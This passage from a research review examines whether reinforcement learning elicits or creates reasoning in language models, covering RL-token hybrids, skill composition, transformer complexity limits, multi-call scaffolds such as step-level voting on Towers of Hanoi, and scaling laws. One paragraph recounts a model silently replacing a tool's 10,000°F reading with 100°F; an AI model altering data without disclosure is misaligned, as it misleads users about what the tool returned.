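Those later tokens are mostly unremarkable. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Of the 9,099 replacements in those answers, about 75% were ordinary words, for example to phrase something differently, and 12% were mathematical formatting. Less than 3% were signs of reflection such as "Wait", though some of these came at useful moments. In one answer, the RL model put "Wait" after a total, and a check for double counting followed.

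Inserting words like "Wait" by rule doesn't work. The base model's score fell to 4.5% when "Wait" was forced wherever the model began a new heading after a formula, and to 0.3% when it was forced straight after "Alright". In a test that inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens, all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong. The RL model had evidently learned when to pause, not just that pausing is good.

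The experiment is good evidence that the base model can carry out most of a solution, since it wrote 96% of the tokens, but weaker evidence that it can reason well alone. The program consults a trained model at every step, as do the hybrids that Venhoff and colleagues built with steering vectors, and the trained model's choices may contribute some of the ability. Each token it supplies also becomes part of the text the base model continues from, so a few choices can redirect the whole answer.

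Zhang and colleagues also compared the three at larger numbers of attempts. The figures are the percentage of problems solved at least once.

| | 1 attempt | 16 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 52.5 | 61.6 |
| RL model | 19.8 | 39.4 | 57.1 | 61.4 |
| Base model with RL tokens | 19.0 | 41.7 | 61.0 | 67.5 |

The base model catches up with the RL model at 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but the combination beats both. Its lead is statistically significant over the RL model but not quite over the base model. Choosing between the two models for each whole answer, with the RL model writing 92% of them, scored only 61.5%. The RL model's own score at 256 attempts therefore seems to understate the value of its choices, because the model also loses variety when used alone. Across 16 answers, the base model used an average of 15.6 different openings,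 the RL model 3.2 and the combination 9.7.

The comparison gives each method the same number of attempts, but the combination uses more computation because it runs two models. Some of the successes at 256 attempts will also be lucky guesses. Zhang and colleagues avoid claiming that RL created solutions the base model could never have written.

### Learning to combine skills

A model can be fairly good at each step of a problem and still fail to solve it. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of solving the problem is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If RL raises each step to 70%, that chance becomes 0.7⁵, or 17%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that RL creates new abilities in this way, without teaching the model any step it could not already do.

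To test this, the researchers invented tasks that pretraining can't have covered. In one, letters stand for the numbers 0 to 25 and the model adds two codes letter by letter, wrapping around after Z, so that ACZ and BBC give BDB. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models trained only on single operations, then attempted chains of two to five. Of the chains that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% became solvable, meaning the model succeeded in at least one in eight attempts. The average success rate on these chains was about 60%. The product of a model's accuracies on the single steps predicted its accuracy on whole chains well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some steps they had already mastered.

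Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts one allows. A model with a 0.24% chance of success has a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, and a 91% chance in 1,000. If the problem takes ten steps, the original model's chance of success per attempt is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million, while the trained model's is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. The elicitation side can fairly say that the original model could already produce each step, but training gives the user a full solution that no reasonable number of samples from that model would have provided.

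Combining different skills is harder than repeating one. Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught models two functions, f and g, separately and kept f(g(x)) out of that training. RL then taught the models to combine functions, including in combinations they had not practised. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) treats this as a case that a change in frequencies alone can't explain.

Other experiments have not reproduced this result. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested a model on chains of algebra problems in which each part needed the result of the one before. RL on chains of three to five parts improved the model greatly when its earlier fine-tuning had included two-part chains. Without any two-part examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could do every part separately. *OMEGA* (2025) used RL to train models on pairs of mathematical skills, one skill at a time. The models often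 scored above 69% on each skill but almost always failed on problems that required both.

Training directly on combined problems works much better. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two ordinary problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. RL on these pairs also raised accuracy on chains of three problems, from 40.3% to 69.4% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 70.1% to 80.4% for one with 14 billion. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that training on the separate skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

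RL doesn't teach models every way of combining skills equally well. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied the Countdown puzzle and represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After RL, the models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on and found solutions with tree shapes they had not seen. They learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and remained unreliable on some of the lopsided shapes.

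These results suggest that RL can extend a combination of skills that the model sometimes gets right, but rarely discovers one when the model has only the separate skills. The invented letter codes don't really contradict this, because every step repeats the same operation and the model doesn't have to decide what to do next. Yuan and colleagues' result is an exception, and *Select and Improve* notes the tension without resolving it.

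### Longer training and harder problems

Another reply to Yue and colleagues is that the RL they tested was too short or too simple. ProRL, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, reported that prolonged RL can expand the range of problems a model solves. Du and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind. When they continued an apparently finished run for another 2,000 steps, the model's lenient score, which ignores format, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. The run had plateaued because its learning rate shrank during training, not because the model had reached a limit on what it could learn.

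They also found some evidence of a change that a fixed vector can't reproduce. They used one sparse autoencoder for all the saved versions of the model so that each feature meant the same thing in every version. Most of the features that RL strengthened were for formatting, and adding them to the base model reproduced the rise in the strict score. A separate group of features mattered for arithmetic, and removing it from the RL model cut its GSM8K score from 35.8% to 24.2%. Setting that group to a high value in the base model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points that RL had added in that comparison. These features stayed active throughout an answer in the RL model but faded in the base model.

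Cai and colleagues tried to get RL to work on problems that the model always fails. In each of three rounds, they measured how many attempts, up to 256, the model needed to solve each training problem. They picked ten problems that it solved only after many attempts and ten that it had just failed to solve, and had a stronger model write solutions to all 20. They trained the original model to imitate these solutions, then trained it with ordinary RL on problems of suitable difficulty.

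Across five models and three tests, this method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the original models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. The original models had failed 538 test problems in all 256 attempts, and the trained models solved 226 of these. But the trained models also failed 38 problems that the original models had solved, so the number of unsolved problems fell only to 350.

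The size of this gain is hard to interpret. The original models would probably have solved some of the 226 problems in a second set of 256 attempts, because a model often misses, by chance, problems that it solves once in several hundred attempts. This doesn't affect the average of 9.8 points, but the low starting scores might. The original Qwen3-8B got 20.3% of MATH-500 right in one attempt, compared with 76.0% for Qwen3-8B-Base in the experiments of Zhang, Lu and colleagues. A version of the same model that DeepSeek had distilled for long reasoning got 15.2%. Scores this low suggest that many answers were cut short or in the wrong format, which training could have fixed without teaching any mathematics. The study also doesn't show what RL can do alone, because training used the stronger model's solutions.

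Researchers have looked inside models for signs that RL creates something new. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained Qwen models on problems of different difficulty and tracked features associated with reasoning words. Thirty-five features grew only when training used problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, compared with five for easy problems and four for medium ones.

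The hard problems were nevertheless the least useful for training. A model trained on them scored 65.0% on MATH-500, while one trained on all the problems scored 72.2%. Many of the features that the hard problems strengthened responded to surface details such as filler words and the letters that label points in geometry. Some rewarded answers contained no reasoning, including one that just stated 40 for a geometry problem and happened to be right. The researchers had also fitted their autoencoder to a model that had finished RL, so they can't tell whether the features were absent from the base model or only weak. Even if the features were new, they would not necessarily give the model new abilities.

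### When each side is right

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu argues that whether RL creates abilities depends on what the base model can already do on a given task. Qu's framework measures this in two ways. *Full-solution support* is how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a realistic number of attempts. *Primitive coverage* is how well the model carries out each necessary step when told which step to do and given the intermediate results. Qu takes the lowest score among the steps, since one unreliable step can spoil the solution.

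If a base model does the separate steps reliably and often writes complete solutions, RL makes those solutions more frequent, and most of the gain should appear at small k, when few answers are sampled per problem. If the model can do the steps but almost never completes a solution, it is limited by composition. If it can't do some of the steps either, it is limited by acquisition and needs more data before RL can help. If it completes solutions but fails the separate steps, the test may be faulty, the model may have memorised the answer, or it may be using a different method from the one the researcher had in mind.

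To test the framework, Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, with 10 wrapping to 0. Applying F and then G to 47291 gives 72914 and then 02914. Each problem chains two to four operations, including at least one of each. Qu fine-tuned three small models on different mixtures of single operations and chains, then gave them all the same 150 steps of GRPO. The table shows the percentage of chains solved in one attempt, before and after RL.

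| Fine-tuning before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G separately, then 100 chains | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G separately, then 300 chains | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |
| F only, then 300 chains | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |

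After separate training, all three models carried out F and G almost perfectly, but none solved a single test chain in 64 attempts. RL then changed nothing for the two Qwen models, because they never wrote a complete solution that it could reward.

Gemma looked just as incapable before RL, which raised its score to 47.6%. Qu found the reason in the training records, where Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 problems at least once in 64 attempts each. Those few successes in 128,000 attempts were enough for RL to start improving the model. This result complicates both positions. The base model could technically already perform the composition, but too rarely for an ordinary test to detect, and RL made that ability usable on problems the model had always failed.

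The last row of the table shows a weakness in the framework. Those models were trained on G only inside chains, and they scored close to zero when Qu tested them on G alone. They could use G within some complete solutions, so testing the steps separately missed a skill they had. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't yet show that primitive coverage predicts anything that full-solution support doesn't. The framework also has no principled threshold between high and low, and the evidence comes from models with fewer than 2 billion parameters on an artificial task.

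Even so, the distinction explains much of the disagreement. The elicitation view is right about RL on problems that a base model already solves sometimes, such as most of GSM8K and MATH-500 for recent Qwen models. On these problems, worked examples, an opening word or more attempts can produce much of the same gain, and even random rewards sometimes help. The view has less support on AIME for a 4-billion-parameter model, where the opening word recovered a third of the gain and the rest came from choices that no simple rule reproduced.

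The scaling view is right when the model lacks some of the steps, since RL has nothing to reward and the missing skills have to come from more or better data. It is partly right when the model has the steps but can't combine them. Further training solved that problem in Qu's experiments, but for the two Qwen models, adding just 100 example chains before RL made the difference. Those models had been unable to carry one operation's result into the next, which a program outside the model could also do.

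## Programs that call a model many times

Some programs ask a model for one step at a time, store each answer and copy it into the prompt for the next call. Researchers have used such programs to complete a puzzle with a million steps and to answer questions about documents far too long for a model to read at once. The model's weights never change, but the gain may not come entirely from an ability it already had, because each call adds computation and the program may do part of the task.

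### What one pass can't compute

Suppose five cups stand in a row, and each instruction in a list rearranges them, for example by swapping the first two and the last two. People work out where each cup ends up by keeping track of the arrangement after every instruction. A transformer that has to answer immediately can only track the cups from one layer to the next, and it has the same number of layers whether the list contains eight instructions or eight hundred. A shortcut is to combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, but this takes one more round each time the list doubles in length.

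Theorists describe this limit with circuits, networks of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, where depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The circuits may get wider as the input grows, and each gate can take any number of inputs and check, for example, whether most of them are 1.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers that don't write out intermediate steps inside the complexity class TC⁰. Under standard conjectures, TC⁰ doesn't include simulating a machine that updates its state with each symbol it reads, as tracking the cups requires, or deciding whether a directed path connects two points in a network. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how this changes when a transformer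 can write tokens before it answers. In the table, n is the length of the input.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more, and still not whether a path exists |
| About n | The final state of any machine with a fixed number of states |
| About n² | Whether a path exists |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that computers can solve in polynomial time |

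The abilities in the lower rows come from constructions with slightly idealised attention and normalisation. These constructions show that a suitable transformer exists, but not that training would produce it. The limits don't depend on those idealisations.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies the limits to existing models. It proves that running a transformer a fixed number of times, whatever its training, still amounts to a circuit of fixed depth. A scaffold can therefore avoid this limit only if the number of passes grows with the input.

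They tested this on a task equivalent to the cups, with 60 possible final arrangements. Small transformers that wrote out the arrangement after every instruction were accurate on lists of every length from 8 to 128 instructions. When He and colleagues erased those steps before the model answered, its accuracy fell to chance, and training with RL made no difference. Models that never wrote out steps did well only on short lists, although adding layers let them handle longer ones.

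He and colleagues also erased the written reasoning of open reasoning models on MATH-500 and AIME, which lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the reasoning, but shuffling whole sentences did not lower it. This is weaker evidence, because nobody knows how well a single pass could do on those problems, and finished reasoning usually contains the answer.

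If a model fails at a long sequential task without written steps, the failure isn't evidence that it lacks the procedure, because a model that has the procedure would fail too. Further training couldn't prevent this. The theory doesn't specify how long a task must be before a particular model fails, but four-digit multiplication is evidently short enough for GPT-5.5 to do without written steps.

### Prompts that can compute anything

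With enough written steps, a single fixed model can in theory compute anything that a computer can. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) construct a transformer and prove that every computable function has a prompt that makes the transformer compute it. The prompt is a program in a tiny language with two tapes of zeros and ones. Its seven instructions are to halt, move left or right, write 0 or 1, and jump if the current cell holds 0 or if it holds 1. The transformer writes down each step as it runs the program, and it works out what is on the tapes from that record.

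Qiu and colleagues' transformer resembles Hsu and Lai's random network, except that the prompt supplies a program instead of a table of values, so it is no stronger evidence of latent ability. They also designed the transformer by hand and assumed exact arithmetic, so their proof doesn't show that training produces anything similar, or that a trained model can follow a long program without errors.

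Cui, Wei and He (2026) point out in *Position* that many proofs of this kind let the numerical precision or the context window (the text a model can read at once) grow with the input. This is another reason the proofs don't describe a real model, since in effect they describe a series of ever larger ones. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) keeps the precision fixed, but its proof still needs a window long enough for the task.

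Cui and colleagues show that the computational power of a system built on a fixed model depends on what the surrounding program does when the context window fills up. If the program replaces old text with a summary, the system has a fixed amount of memory, however long it runs. If the program slides the window along a queue of text, the memory grows in proportion to the input. If the program can run Python code, the system can compute anything computable, even if the model contributes nothing.

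Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, built a scaffold that leaves all the arithmetic to the model. They wrote 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operations each. Without the scaffold, the model got the whole expression and could write out its reasoning in a single reply. With it, the model chose the next operation, a program fetched the two numbers, the model calculated the result, and the program put it back into the expression. The program gave no feedback on whether a step was right.

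On expressions with 30 operations, the loop beat the single reply by 23 points with Llama3.1-8B, 18 with Qwen3-8B and 35 with GLM4.5-air. Across all expressions, GLM4.5-air's accuracy rose from 72.9% to 83.4%. Its mathematical mistakes fell from 341 to 126, but failures caused by a cut-off or wrongly formatted reply rose from 11 to 90. On short expressions, the loop did no better and sometimes did worse, since one bad call is enough to make the answer wrong.

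This is fairly clean evidence for the elicitation view's premise that a model can have abilities it doesn't use. The model could write out its steps in both set-ups, so the limits of a single pass don't explain the gap. It could evidently do most of the separate steps, but it kept track of them badly over a long reply.

### A million calls without a mistake

The more calls a program makes, the more likely it is that at least one will go wrong. If a model is right 99% of the time on each call, 30 calls all succeed about 74% of the time, and a million calls practically never do. This is why Millidge expected long programs to need heavy error correction. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried a simple kind in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, deciding every step by a vote among the model's answers.

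The test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

1. The program gives the model the previous move, the current position of every disk and a rule for choosing the next move.
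2. The model replies with one move and the position that results from it.
3. The program discards the reply if it is in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens.
4. The program repeats the request until one answer has k more votes than any other, and then passes the new position to the next step.

Suppose the right answer gets each vote with probability p, a single wrong answer gets the rest, and the votes are independent. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and turn every right vote into a wrong one and vice versa. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and it is ((1 − p)/p)^k times as likely as the first. Every winning sequence has a mirror image like this, so the wrong answer is ((1 − p)/p)^k times as likely to win as the right one. The chance of getting the step right is therefore

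1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The chance of getting all s steps of a task right is this number raised to the power s. The table uses p = 0.99 and a million steps.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong step | Chance that all million steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | about 10⁻⁴³⁶⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | about 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |
| 5 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 99.99% |

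Raising the required lead, k, by one makes a wrong step 99 times rarer but takes only about one more vote per step. The lead needed therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. The worst case is when all wrong votes go to the same answer, because wrong votes spread over several answers are less likely to win.

Meyerson and colleagues ran the puzzle with k = 3 and gpt-4.1-mini, a cheap model that OpenAI hadn't trained to reason at length, and every move was correct. They had estimated from a sample of steps that k = 3 would succeed at least 95% of the time. By the formula, that requires the model to get about 99.64% of single steps right. The reasoning model o3-mini made fewer mistakes per step, but they estimated that using it would cost thousands of dollars more.

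Giving each call several moves would make voting more expensive, because two replies would agree only if they matched on every move. The formulas imply that, for a 95% chance of success with p = 0.99, 100 moves per call would cost about twice as much as one move per call, and 1,000 would cost about 17,000 times as much.

### Who divides the problem

Meyerson and colleagues divided the puzzle into single moves and told the model how to choose each one. Every prompt contained a rule that solves the puzzle for any even number of disks. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. They included the rule to test how well a model carries out a plan without also testing whether it can devise one. Models given no instructions suggested the same rule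 most often, so gpt-4.1-mini might have come up with it. An ordinary program could also follow the rule without any model.

The prompt meets the criterion for an aid that exposes a latent ability, since it is short, the same for every step, and general enough to cover positions it doesn't mention. The scaffold mainly adds computation, with more than three million model calls. The result is therefore strong evidence that a small model can apply a given rule very reliably when a program manages everything else.

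The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent, but they weren't entirely. One step took 18 votes. The smallest disk had just moved, and the only legal move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. In some replies, the model read the list of disks on the third peg from the wrong end, took disk 14 for the top one, and moved disk 13 onto it. These replies gave the same wrong move but wrote the new position in two different ways, which split their votes, and the right answer eventually won.

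The outcome might have been different if the wrong replies had all given the same position. Suppose that on one of the million steps, the model prefers a particular wrong answer 60% of the time. With k = 4, the right answer wins that step only 16% of the time, which lowers the chance of finishing the puzzle from 99% to 16%. Raising k to 5 lowers it further, to 12%. Discarding replies that were too long or badly formatted helped, because those replies were wrong on the same steps more often than chance would predict. Meyerson and colleagues suggest, but did not test, rewording the prompt between votes or mixing different models.

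*LEAD* (2026) uses one isolated call per move as a baseline on the same puzzle and explains that isolation keeps earlier mistakes from building up in the text the model reads. However, when a call includes only the current position, the model cannot detect that an earlier call went wrong.

Most problems don't come with a list of small steps, and Meyerson and colleagues call it an open question whether some important problems have no such steps, or none that anyone could feasibly find. To begin exploring this, they ran a small test on multiplication in which gpt-4.1-mini proposed ways to split each problem into two simpler ones, with a rule for combining the results, and then voted on the proposals. The program repeated this on the parts and combined their answers. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit by five-digit product in the test and about 95% of the six-digit ones. This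 is encouraging, but few problems have a better-known division into parts than multiplication.

### Letting the model write the program

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let the model decide how to divide up a much wider range of tasks. Their program stores the user's whole prompt as a variable in a Python session and tells the model only how long the prompt is, how it begins and how to access the rest. The model writes code, the program runs it, and the model sees a shortened version of the printed output. The code can search the text, cut it into pieces, and call a model on every piece in a loop, so a few lines can launch thousands of calls. At recursion depth 1 these are ordinary model calls, but at greater depths the called models can also run code and make their own calls.

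Keeping data in variables also stops the model from changing it. In *Virtual Machinations*, Meijer gives the example of a weather tool that returns 10,000°F for Palo Alto. The model treats the figure as a mistake and silently replaces it with 100°F. Meijer proposed letting the model handle only the names of variables, while an outside program keeps track of their values.

Two of the tests in *Recursive Language Models* suit this design especially well. OOLONG gives the model a long list of questions and asks something that depends on each question's type, which the text doesn't state, so the model has to label almost every entry and combine the labels. OOLONG-Pairs asks about pairs of entries, which takes far more comparisons. The table shows scores out of 100. In the GPT-5 runs, the smaller GPT-5-mini handled the inner calls.

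| Set-up | GPT-5, OOLONG | GPT-5, Pairs | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder, Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 44.0 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Code, no inner calls | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| Depth 1 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Depth 2 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

Even without inner calls, access to code raised GPT-5's score on pairs from almost nothing to 43.9, probably because Python can easily compare every pair of entries once it has some way to label them. But labelling takes a model, and without inner calls Qwen3-Coder resorted to matching keywords. Qwen3-Coder also often made syntax errors that spread through the inner calls, and Zhang and colleagues attribute its lower scores at greater depths to these errors. The tests had only 50 OOLONG tasks and 20 for pairs, so differences of a few points mean little.

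On another test, each question came with 1,000 documents totaling 6 to 11 million tokens, but GPT-5 could read only 272,000 at a time. The depth-1 system answered 91.3% correctly. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, got 94.0% when the documents were stored in a file, so storing the text outside the model may matter more here than recursion.

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated part of the work with other models, on 20 questions per test. Depth 1 raised DeepSeek v3.2 from 0% to 42.1% on OOLONG but lowered Kimi K2 from 86.6% to 60.0%, and depth 2 was worse for both. DeepSeek's 0% isn't a fair measure of its ability. In a zero-scoring run that Wang examined, the model had found the answers but written them as long explanations instead of in the required format. The scaffold also hurt performance on a simple search for a phrase in a long text, which both models got completely right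 without it. When asked at depth 2 to find the "magic numbers" in a text, DeepSeek answered with the ones from nuclear physics. It also took 344.5 seconds per question, up from 3.6.

The most useful test for the elicitation debate is LongCoT-mini, a set of problems with many interdependent parts. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 alone, then as a recursive model at depth 1, and finally with human hints on how to break the problems down. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

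| | All | Mathematics | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| Recursive | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| Recursive, with hints | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

In chess and logic, the model divided the problems mostly without help, and Python may account for much of the gain, since programs are good at searching through moves and cases. In mathematics and computer science, the recursive model did far worse than the model alone without the hints and somewhat better with them. So it could solve enough of the parts but was bad at finding the right ones. The hints are a fairly light aid, but they supply the kind of human knowledge that, on the scaling view, better models should not need.

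Training can teach a model to use this kind of scaffold. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,000 examples of Qwen3-Coder working recursively on unrelated tasks, and its scores when working recursively rose by a median of 28%. Later work builds the calls into the model's own output. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), the model writes a marker and a subproblem, which pauses the current text and opens a fresh one. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) treats these calls as a skill to learn. While the model works on a subproblem, it reads only that subproblem's text, and only the answer goes back to the calling text. Because the model learns to use the scaffold, later comparisons between "the model" and "the model with a scaffold" may no longer separate the two.

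### Whether a scaffold can supply ideas

When Claude 3.5 was current, two commenters on an AI forum argued about whether scaffolds could turn such models into researchers. The first said that a scaffold can't bring out an ability the model doesn't already have in some strong sense, and that if a model is far worse than people at research, only a better model can close the gap, unless the scaffold uses an amount of computation that is unreasonable by a complexity theorist's standards.

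The second commenter objected that written steps make transformers more powerful, and that an automated research system would do worse without searching the literature. The first agreed but called these one-time gains. Written steps let a model do more work on each problem, but nearly every system already uses them, and searching only brings in what people have already done. In the first commenter's view, the hard part of research is coming up with hypotheses worth testing, choosing between them, and interpreting the results. Papers rarely describe how researchers do this, so a scaffold has little information about it to use.

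The second commenter replied that almost all research improves on existing work or combines known ideas, often in ways that look obvious afterwards. They suggested that a system that can search everything and consider many papers at once might make up for poor judgement, particularly where experiments are quick and there are good measures of success. They admitted that their own kind of research might have influenced this view.

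The claim that the gains are one-time now looks weaker. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer's computational power keeps growing with the number of steps it writes. The first commenter expected the context window to limit this growth, but the Hanoi system made over three million calls without needing a long text in any of them, and the recursive systems processed millions of tokens. Step-level voting is also efficient in complexity-theory terms, since the computation it requires grows only slightly faster than the number of steps.

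The claim about reach has held up better. Voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one at every step, and if someone knows what the steps are. GPT-5.2 often failed to identify the steps in LongCoT-mini's mathematics problems. This also counts against the second commenter, because combining known ideas still requires seeing which ones fit together. The small models that learned separate skills and then failed at problems requiring both had the same difficulty. The chess and logic scores give the second commenter more support, because the model found a good approach to those problems without hints.

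None of these experiments tested research ideas. Voting is a poor way to choose among research ideas, because an unusual idea loses even if it is right. With a reliable check, such as a proof checker or a quick experiment, a program can instead sample until an idea passes, but this works only if the model produces the right idea at least occasionally.

The first commenter's low opinion of the models of the time doesn't apply to current ones, which are far better at research. The commenter said better models were needed, but the newer models also run inside better scaffolds, so their progress alone doesn't settle the argument.

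## Reliable reasoning from larger training runs

The commenter who doubted that scaffolds could supply research ideas concluded that only better models would. Advocates of scaling believe much the same about reasoning in general, citing the history of AI and measurements of the gains from further training.

### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton described a pattern that recurred over 70 years of AI research. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helped for a while, but then progress levelled off and a simpler method that used far more computation overtook it. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Sutton gives similar accounts of Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and attributes the pattern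 to the falling price of computation. Researchers who assume a fixed amount of computation soon have far more available, and general methods make better use of the increase.

If the pattern holds for language models, hints like those that helped GPT-5.2 break down mathematics problems will stop being useful once a model can find the parts unaided. But Sutton names both learning and search as methods that keep improving with more computation. A program that samples a model many times and keeps the answer that wins a vote or passes a proof checker is doing search. His argument therefore counts against scaffolds that contain human knowledge about a task, but gives no reason to prefer a larger training run to a million model calls. His examples, from a handful of fields, are decent evidence that hand-coded knowledge loses in the long run, but not that language models are the general method that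 will win.

### What larger pretraining runs buy

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss falls smoothly as training grows. It follows a power law,

loss ≈ (C₀ / C)^α

where C is the amount of computation, and C₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to the data. Kaplan and colleagues put α at about 0.05. Ten times more computation then cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times more. The returns are small, but they are very regular. According to the review *From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the power laws held across more than seven orders of magnitude. Developers could therefore train small models and predict how a much more expensive one would do.

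Kaplan and colleagues also recommended growing models faster than their training data, as *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) notes. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind overturned that advice in 2022. Their law has separate terms for the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Some prediction error would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A larger model reduces only the part of the error that depends on parameter count, so it gains less and less unless the training data grows too. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters.

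Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested whether models that predict text better also reason better. They used chess, where they could control all the data. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then used RL on chess puzzles. A model's loss on human games predicted how well it would solve puzzles after a given amount of RL. Models with more pretraining also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text showed the same pattern.

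Shen and colleagues also studied how to divide a fixed budget between pretraining and RL. They found that nearly all of a small budget should go to pretraining, but that the best share for RL rose as the budget grew, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. These models are tiny by current standards, but the result suggests that pretraining and RL complement each other, and that scaling only one wastes money.

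*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes the stronger claim that pretraining sets the ceiling on a model's abilities, because post-training can't elicit an ability that pretraining never supplied. It cites a model that matched OpenAI's o1-preview after fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples, and infers that pretraining had already supplied the ability to reason. This is the elicitation view's main evidence, used here to support the scaling view. But the argument assumes that all post-training is elicitation, which the experiments on RL with combined skills give reason to doubt.

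### What more reinforcement learning buys

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a similar law for RL, using more than 400,000 hours of computation on GPUs, the chips that train most AI models. The share of attempts that succeeded, R, followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the score before RL, A is the ceiling that the score approaches, and B sets how steeply the score rises. The model has made half of its possible gain when C reaches C_mid. If B is 1, it reaches 90% of the gain at nine times C_mid and 99% at 99 times C_mid. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the scores up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

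The ceiling limits how reliable RL alone can make a model. With the best recipe that Khatri and colleagues found, the ceiling A was 0.61 on held-out mathematics problems, so the model would still fail about two attempts in five however long it trained. Computing the model's output scores at higher numerical precision had raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and using a larger model raised it too. Some recipes that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings, so comparing recipes only in short runs could have favoured the wrong one.

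Most RL runs stop well before the ceiling, on the part of the curve where each doubling of computation adds about the same number of points. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both the S-curve and this simpler straight line to the first 200 steps of training, then continued the runs to 350 steps. The two fits were almost indistinguishable up to step 200. After that, a model trained on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. The forecasts were good for mathematics but much less reliable for programming and planning. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to held-out problems from the same collection they trained on, so the regularity they found may not extend to other kinds of task.

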